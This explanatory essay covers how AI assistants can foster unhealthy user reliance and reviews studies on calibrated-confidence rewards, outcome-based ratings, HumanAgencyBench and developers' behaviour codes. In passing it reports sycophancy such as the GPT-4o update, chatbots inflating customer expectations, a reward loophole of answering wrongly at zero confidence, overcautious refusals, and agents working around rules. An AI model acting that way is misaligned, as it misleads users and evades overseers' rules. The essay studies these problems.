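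It is not clear that preference training makes assistants take over. The researchers also tested one of the reward models used for this kind of training, built to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt an assistant into taking over, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 produce 32 replies to each, and used the reward model to choose among them. Choosing from more replies did not much change the share of disempowering ones. So this reward model did not favour such replies, as users apparently did, but it did not discourage them either. The prompts were artificial and the grading was noisy, so the test could have missed a modest effect.

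Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem. They add that developers now train on much more than human ratings, including text generated from written principles, though ratings remain central.

### Rewarding honest confidence

If approval is a poor guide, a developer can reward something else. For questions with a known answer, developers commonly give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one. This removes the reward for flattery, but a confident guess that turns out right scores as much as real knowledge, and admitting doubt scores nothing.

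Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state its confidence *q*, between 0 and 1, along with its answer. They then used this reward:

*R* = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²

Here *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, which forecasters use to grade probabilities. Suppose the model's best answer has a 70% chance of being right.

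| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 |
| 70% | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 |
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.45 |

A model gets the highest average reward by stating its true chance *p* of being right. That average is *p*², so the model also gains by finding an answer that is more likely to be right.

Without the first term, a model could get a perfect Brier score by giving an obviously wrong answer with 0% confidence. The choice of penalty also matters. The logarithmic score, another common penalty, has no upper limit. Under it, a model that had an even chance of being right and reported 50% confidence would earn an average reward of −0.19, so it would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence, which earns 0. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also stresses that the bounded Brier penalty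 closes this loophole.

Damani and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. With the ordinary reward, it got 63.0% right, and its stated confidence was off by 37 percentage points on average. With the new reward, it got 62.1% right, and its confidence was off by 3 points. Resolution also improved from 0.50, which is chance level, to 0.69.

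The improvement carried over only partly to other subjects. On six other sets of questions, the model's stated confidence was still off by 21 points, compared with 46 after training with the ordinary reward and 40 before either kind of training. The model also wrote more than twice as much text per question, because it reasoned about its doubts. Without that reasoning, it was nearly as brief as the ordinary version, and its confidence on the original task was off by 9 points. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same reward and adds confidence statements during the model's reasoning.

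This approach would help the manager decide which delivery dates to check. It needs a known right answer for every training question, so it can't be used to grade the tone of a letter or advice on moving home. It also changes only what the assistant expresses, and readers often misjudge or ignore expressions of doubt. A model can also state its confidence honestly and still do all of the learner's homework.

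### Rating after the consequences

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) kept the ratings but collected them later. In their main setting, a shop's chatbot advises a customer who can't see all the features of three products. In ordinary preference training, the rater judges the chatbot after the conversation. In their version, the customer first decides whether to buy, a language model simulates what happens next, and the rater sees the outcome before judging the chatbot.

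Ordinary training rewards the chatbot for making customers expect too much. Even an imperfect simulation can remove this incentive if a separate model works out the outcome without seeing the conversation, because exaggeration then can't change whether the television has the resolution the customer wanted. If the simulator is wrong about the world, though, it could still train the chatbot to give bad advice.

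Liang and colleagues used language models as the raters in training and then tested two chatbots on 200 people. The participants had a requirement to meet, talked to a chatbot and decided whether to buy a product. They then rated the chatbot. Those who had bought a product learned whether it met the requirement, and all the participants rated the chatbot again.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after outcomes |
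|---|---|---|
| First rating (scale of 1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

The value was −1 for a product that failed the requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable product at the lowest price. On average, people who used the first chatbot would have done better to buy nothing, but they were just as satisfied as the others at first. A company that compared the two chatbots by users' first ratings would have seen no reason to prefer the second.

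The problem was probably at its worst in this experiment, because customers had no way to check a claim before they rated it. The consequences were also unusually clear, since a customer finds out at once whether a television has the resolution. To use this method for the learner, a developer would have to simulate what she could write in December if the assistant drafted her letters until then. The evidence on skill comes mostly from single sessions, so the developer would be guessing about the thing in dispute. It might be better to ask real users a month later, though many won't answer, and those who do may not connect their difficulties with the assistant.

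### Stopping at the user's decision

The third alternative needs no ratings. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained a coding assistant to write the predictable parts of a program and stop where the programmer has a real choice. The idea comes from empowerment, a measure of roughly how much a person's next action affects what happens later. Writing a line that anyone could guess gives the programmer little influence, so the assistant might as well write it.

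Ellis and colleagues took finished programs, cut each off at a random point and had a language model estimate the probability of the text that followed. They trained the assistant on the longest stretch of that text whose total probability stayed above a threshold. In the version they tested on people, the threshold was about 6%. This is stricter than it sounds, because the total probability falls with each piece of text. If each piece has an 87% chance, the total falls to about 6% after 20 pieces.

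Eighteen people tried this assistant and an untrained one that wrote up to 20 pieces at a time. They didn't know which was which, and 14 said they would rather use the trained one. It made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 from the untrained one, and its suggestions were about half as long. People accepted 8.1% of them, compared with 6.2%, and later deleted less of what they had accepted.

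So an assistant can be more popular when it does less, at least among programmers who would otherwise have to correct its work. This counts against the view that users always want as much help as possible. But the trained assistant also wrote shorter suggestions, so some of its appeal may come from brevity alone. All the tasks were competitive programming problems, and another AI model wrote the programs used for training.

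Using predictability to decide what to leave to the user has a deeper problem. For a learner, the predictable parts are often what she needs to practise. She can't yet finish "I look forward to", as any fluent writer could. A predictable choice can also be important, such as agreeing, as usual, to a client's request for an earlier delivery. The method suits a skilled person who finds routine work tedious, so it suits the manager better than the learner.

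### A test of how models behave

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on six behaviours to see whether ordinary assistants support users' agency. A language model wrote 500 test messages for each behaviour, and another graded the replies by taking points off for listed faults.

| Behaviour | Average score |
|---|---|
| Keeping to the user's unusual values | 42.1% |
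| Correcting misinformation | 39.6% |
| Leaving important decisions to the user | 39.2% |
| Encouraging learning | 33.5% |
| Keeping social boundaries | 33.0% |
| Asking clarifying questions | 24.2% |

The most relevant tests here are those on learning, in which the user asks for guidance and tells the assistant not to give the answer. For example, a statistics student wants help working out why a figure in her analysis keeps falling. The typical reply explained everything and then stated the answer. Claude 4.1 Opus did best with 62.0%, and the best OpenAI model, GPT-5, scored 42.9%. Many assistants did the work for users even though the users had told them they were trying to learn.

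Scores also changed a great deal between versions, and general progress evidently doesn't consistently raise or lower them. Several Claude 3.5 models scored around 90% for keeping social boundaries, which meant declining to act as a user's partner or personal adviser, but the Claude 4 models scored between 12% and 24%. A dozen older models almost never asked a clarifying question, while the newest ones scored 62% to 81% on that measure.

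Sturgeon and colleagues rightly warn against treating the scores as a target. Every test is a single message, and some of the grading rules are debatable. For example, an assistant loses points for deciding whether someone should quit a job, even if she asked it to decide and explained why. The main grader, OpenAI's o3, agreed moderately with the average of several human raters, and more closely than individual raters agreed with one another. The newest models in these results date from 2025, so the scores may be a poor guide to the assistants of December 2026.

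### What the written rules require

Developers also publish documents that describe how their models should behave. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out Anthropic's rules, which the company also uses in training. Under these rules, reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, so Claude should just provide it. That changes if she has said she wants to improve her own skills, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it isn't in her interest. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should provide it while showing that it cares about her having other sources of support too.

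This is close to what appropriate reliance means here, because it sets no limit on how much people delegate and treats the manager and the learner differently.

OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec, which tells models not to be sycophantic. In October 2025 OpenAI added a section on users' ties to the wider world, to discourage language that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. It would apply to a lonely user who talks to ChatGPT every night, but not to someone who has it write all her letters.

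Microsoft published a draft code for its own models in September 2026. As THE Journal reported in "Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control", the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing the task. Models must accept shutdown, and must fail a task rather than work around a rule. For people who hand whole jobs to agents, this means that an agent that can't open a file should stop, even if a workaround would let it finish the job. This kind of control does little for learners, because they can have full control of an assistant and still let it do everything for them.

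It is unclear how far these rules change behaviour, and Lawfare raises the same question about Anthropic's constitution. The clearest warning is OpenAI's GPT-4o update, which was sycophantic even though the company's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy. Anthropic acknowledges on the constitution's web page that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect the document's ideals. Sturgeon and colleagues tested Claude models released before the constitution, and Sharma and colleagues studied conversations that also predate it, so neither study shows whether it works. Microsoft had not yet used its draft in training at the time of publication, and a revision is meant to guide development from 2027.

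A company could test its rule on reliance fairly easily by sending the same request for a letter with and without the sentence "I'm trying to learn to write these myself", and counting how often the added sentence changes what the model does. It could repeat the test ten messages into a conversation, since a model may follow the rule at first and later go back to writing whole letters.

### More use or more trust

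Companies have an obvious reason to want people to use their assistants more. OpenAI looks at patterns of use when it tests an update, and a model that people consult more often will tend to look better. Sharma and colleagues compare the risk with social media, where people slowly grew dependent on products they had mixed feelings about.

How strong this incentive is depends on how a company makes money. If it charges by the amount of text or shows advertisements, every extra request can bring in money. If users pay a fixed monthly fee, the company has to pay for the computing power that extra requests use, and it mainly needs people to keep subscribing. It still benefits from dependence, because a person who can no longer write a letter without the assistant is unlikely to cancel.

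Companies also need people to trust their products. The GPT-4o episode shows this incentive, since OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release, even though trial users had liked it. Employers who buy assistants for their staff have a further reason to care, because mistakes cost them money.

But trust protects users only from harms they notice. People could see that GPT-4o was flattering them, and many of Liang's customers would have returned the television. A learner whose writing has stopped improving sees only good letters, so she has nothing to complain about, and the two incentives both favor giving her the letter. It seems unwise to expect competition to fix that unless schools and employers start to measure what people can do without the assistant and use the results to decide which assistants to buy.

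Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that commercial incentives may also explain why Claude's scores for social boundaries fell so far. That is possible, but they have no direct evidence for it. Anthropic might instead have decided that the older models refused too many harmless requests.

### Who decides what a user would endorse

"Reliance a person would endorse on reflection" is a good standard, but it is hard to apply because the reflection usually hasn't happened, so somebody has to guess its result. The company can easily conclude that people endorse whatever they keep paying for, and the model may substitute its own idea of a good life for the user's. Sharma and colleagues argue that even a well-meant substitution by an assistant takes something from the user, because people have to discover their values for themselves. By their definition, losing a skill is not in itself a harm. A sailor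 who uses satellite navigation and forgets how to steer by the stars is harmed only if she needed the skill to live by her own values.

Asking the user is better than either kind of guess, though her answer depends on when and how the program asks. If a letter is due in ten minutes, she will say she wants it done. If a survey describes her habit as letting a machine tell her what to think, she may express more regret than she feels. It would be fairest to ask at a calm moment, in neutral words, and to let her change her mind later.

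The public could have a say in the defaults for people who never answer. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that no single default could suit the 500 million people who then used ChatGPT each week, and that it was exploring more democratic ways to choose defaults. Cooper and Zafiroglu would go further and have companies discuss with the public what these systems are for. A public vote could reasonably decide whether an assistant should end every answer with an offer to do more, but not whether a particular woman wants to learn to write letters.

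### Telling a learner from someone in a hurry

The model therefore has to infer what the user wants from the current request. The learner may say so outright. Otherwise, someone who pastes in her own draft and asks about one verb is probably practising, while someone who pastes in a client's email and types "reply" probably just wants a reply written. A school account or a saved preference can also be a clue. These clues can mislead, since a busy manager may also ask about one verb, and the learner will sometimes just want the letter.

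When an assistant has no more clues about whether a user is a learner, its best guess depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Suppose a finished letter deprives a learner of practice that she values at 10 minutes, while an unwanted hint makes anyone else spend 2 minutes asking again. Hints are then the better default only if more than one in six of the people who send such a request are learners, which is unlikely in an office.

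Asking all users whether they want to learn, with a question they can answer in one click and 5 seconds, is better than writing the letter straight away if at least one user in 120 is a learner. Asking again before each of forty emails would be a nuisance, so the assistant should remember the answer. If a learner says she just needs the letter today, the assistant should write it immediately.

Newer models ask clarifying questions much more often than older ones did, but this behavior can be fragile. One version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 67% on the part of HumanAgencyBench that tests it, and its score dropped after almost any addition to the request, even a word limit. To ask the question reliably, a developer could put it in the program's settings and pass the answer to the model with every request. The model would still have to act on the answer, which many assistants failed to do for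 the statistics student.
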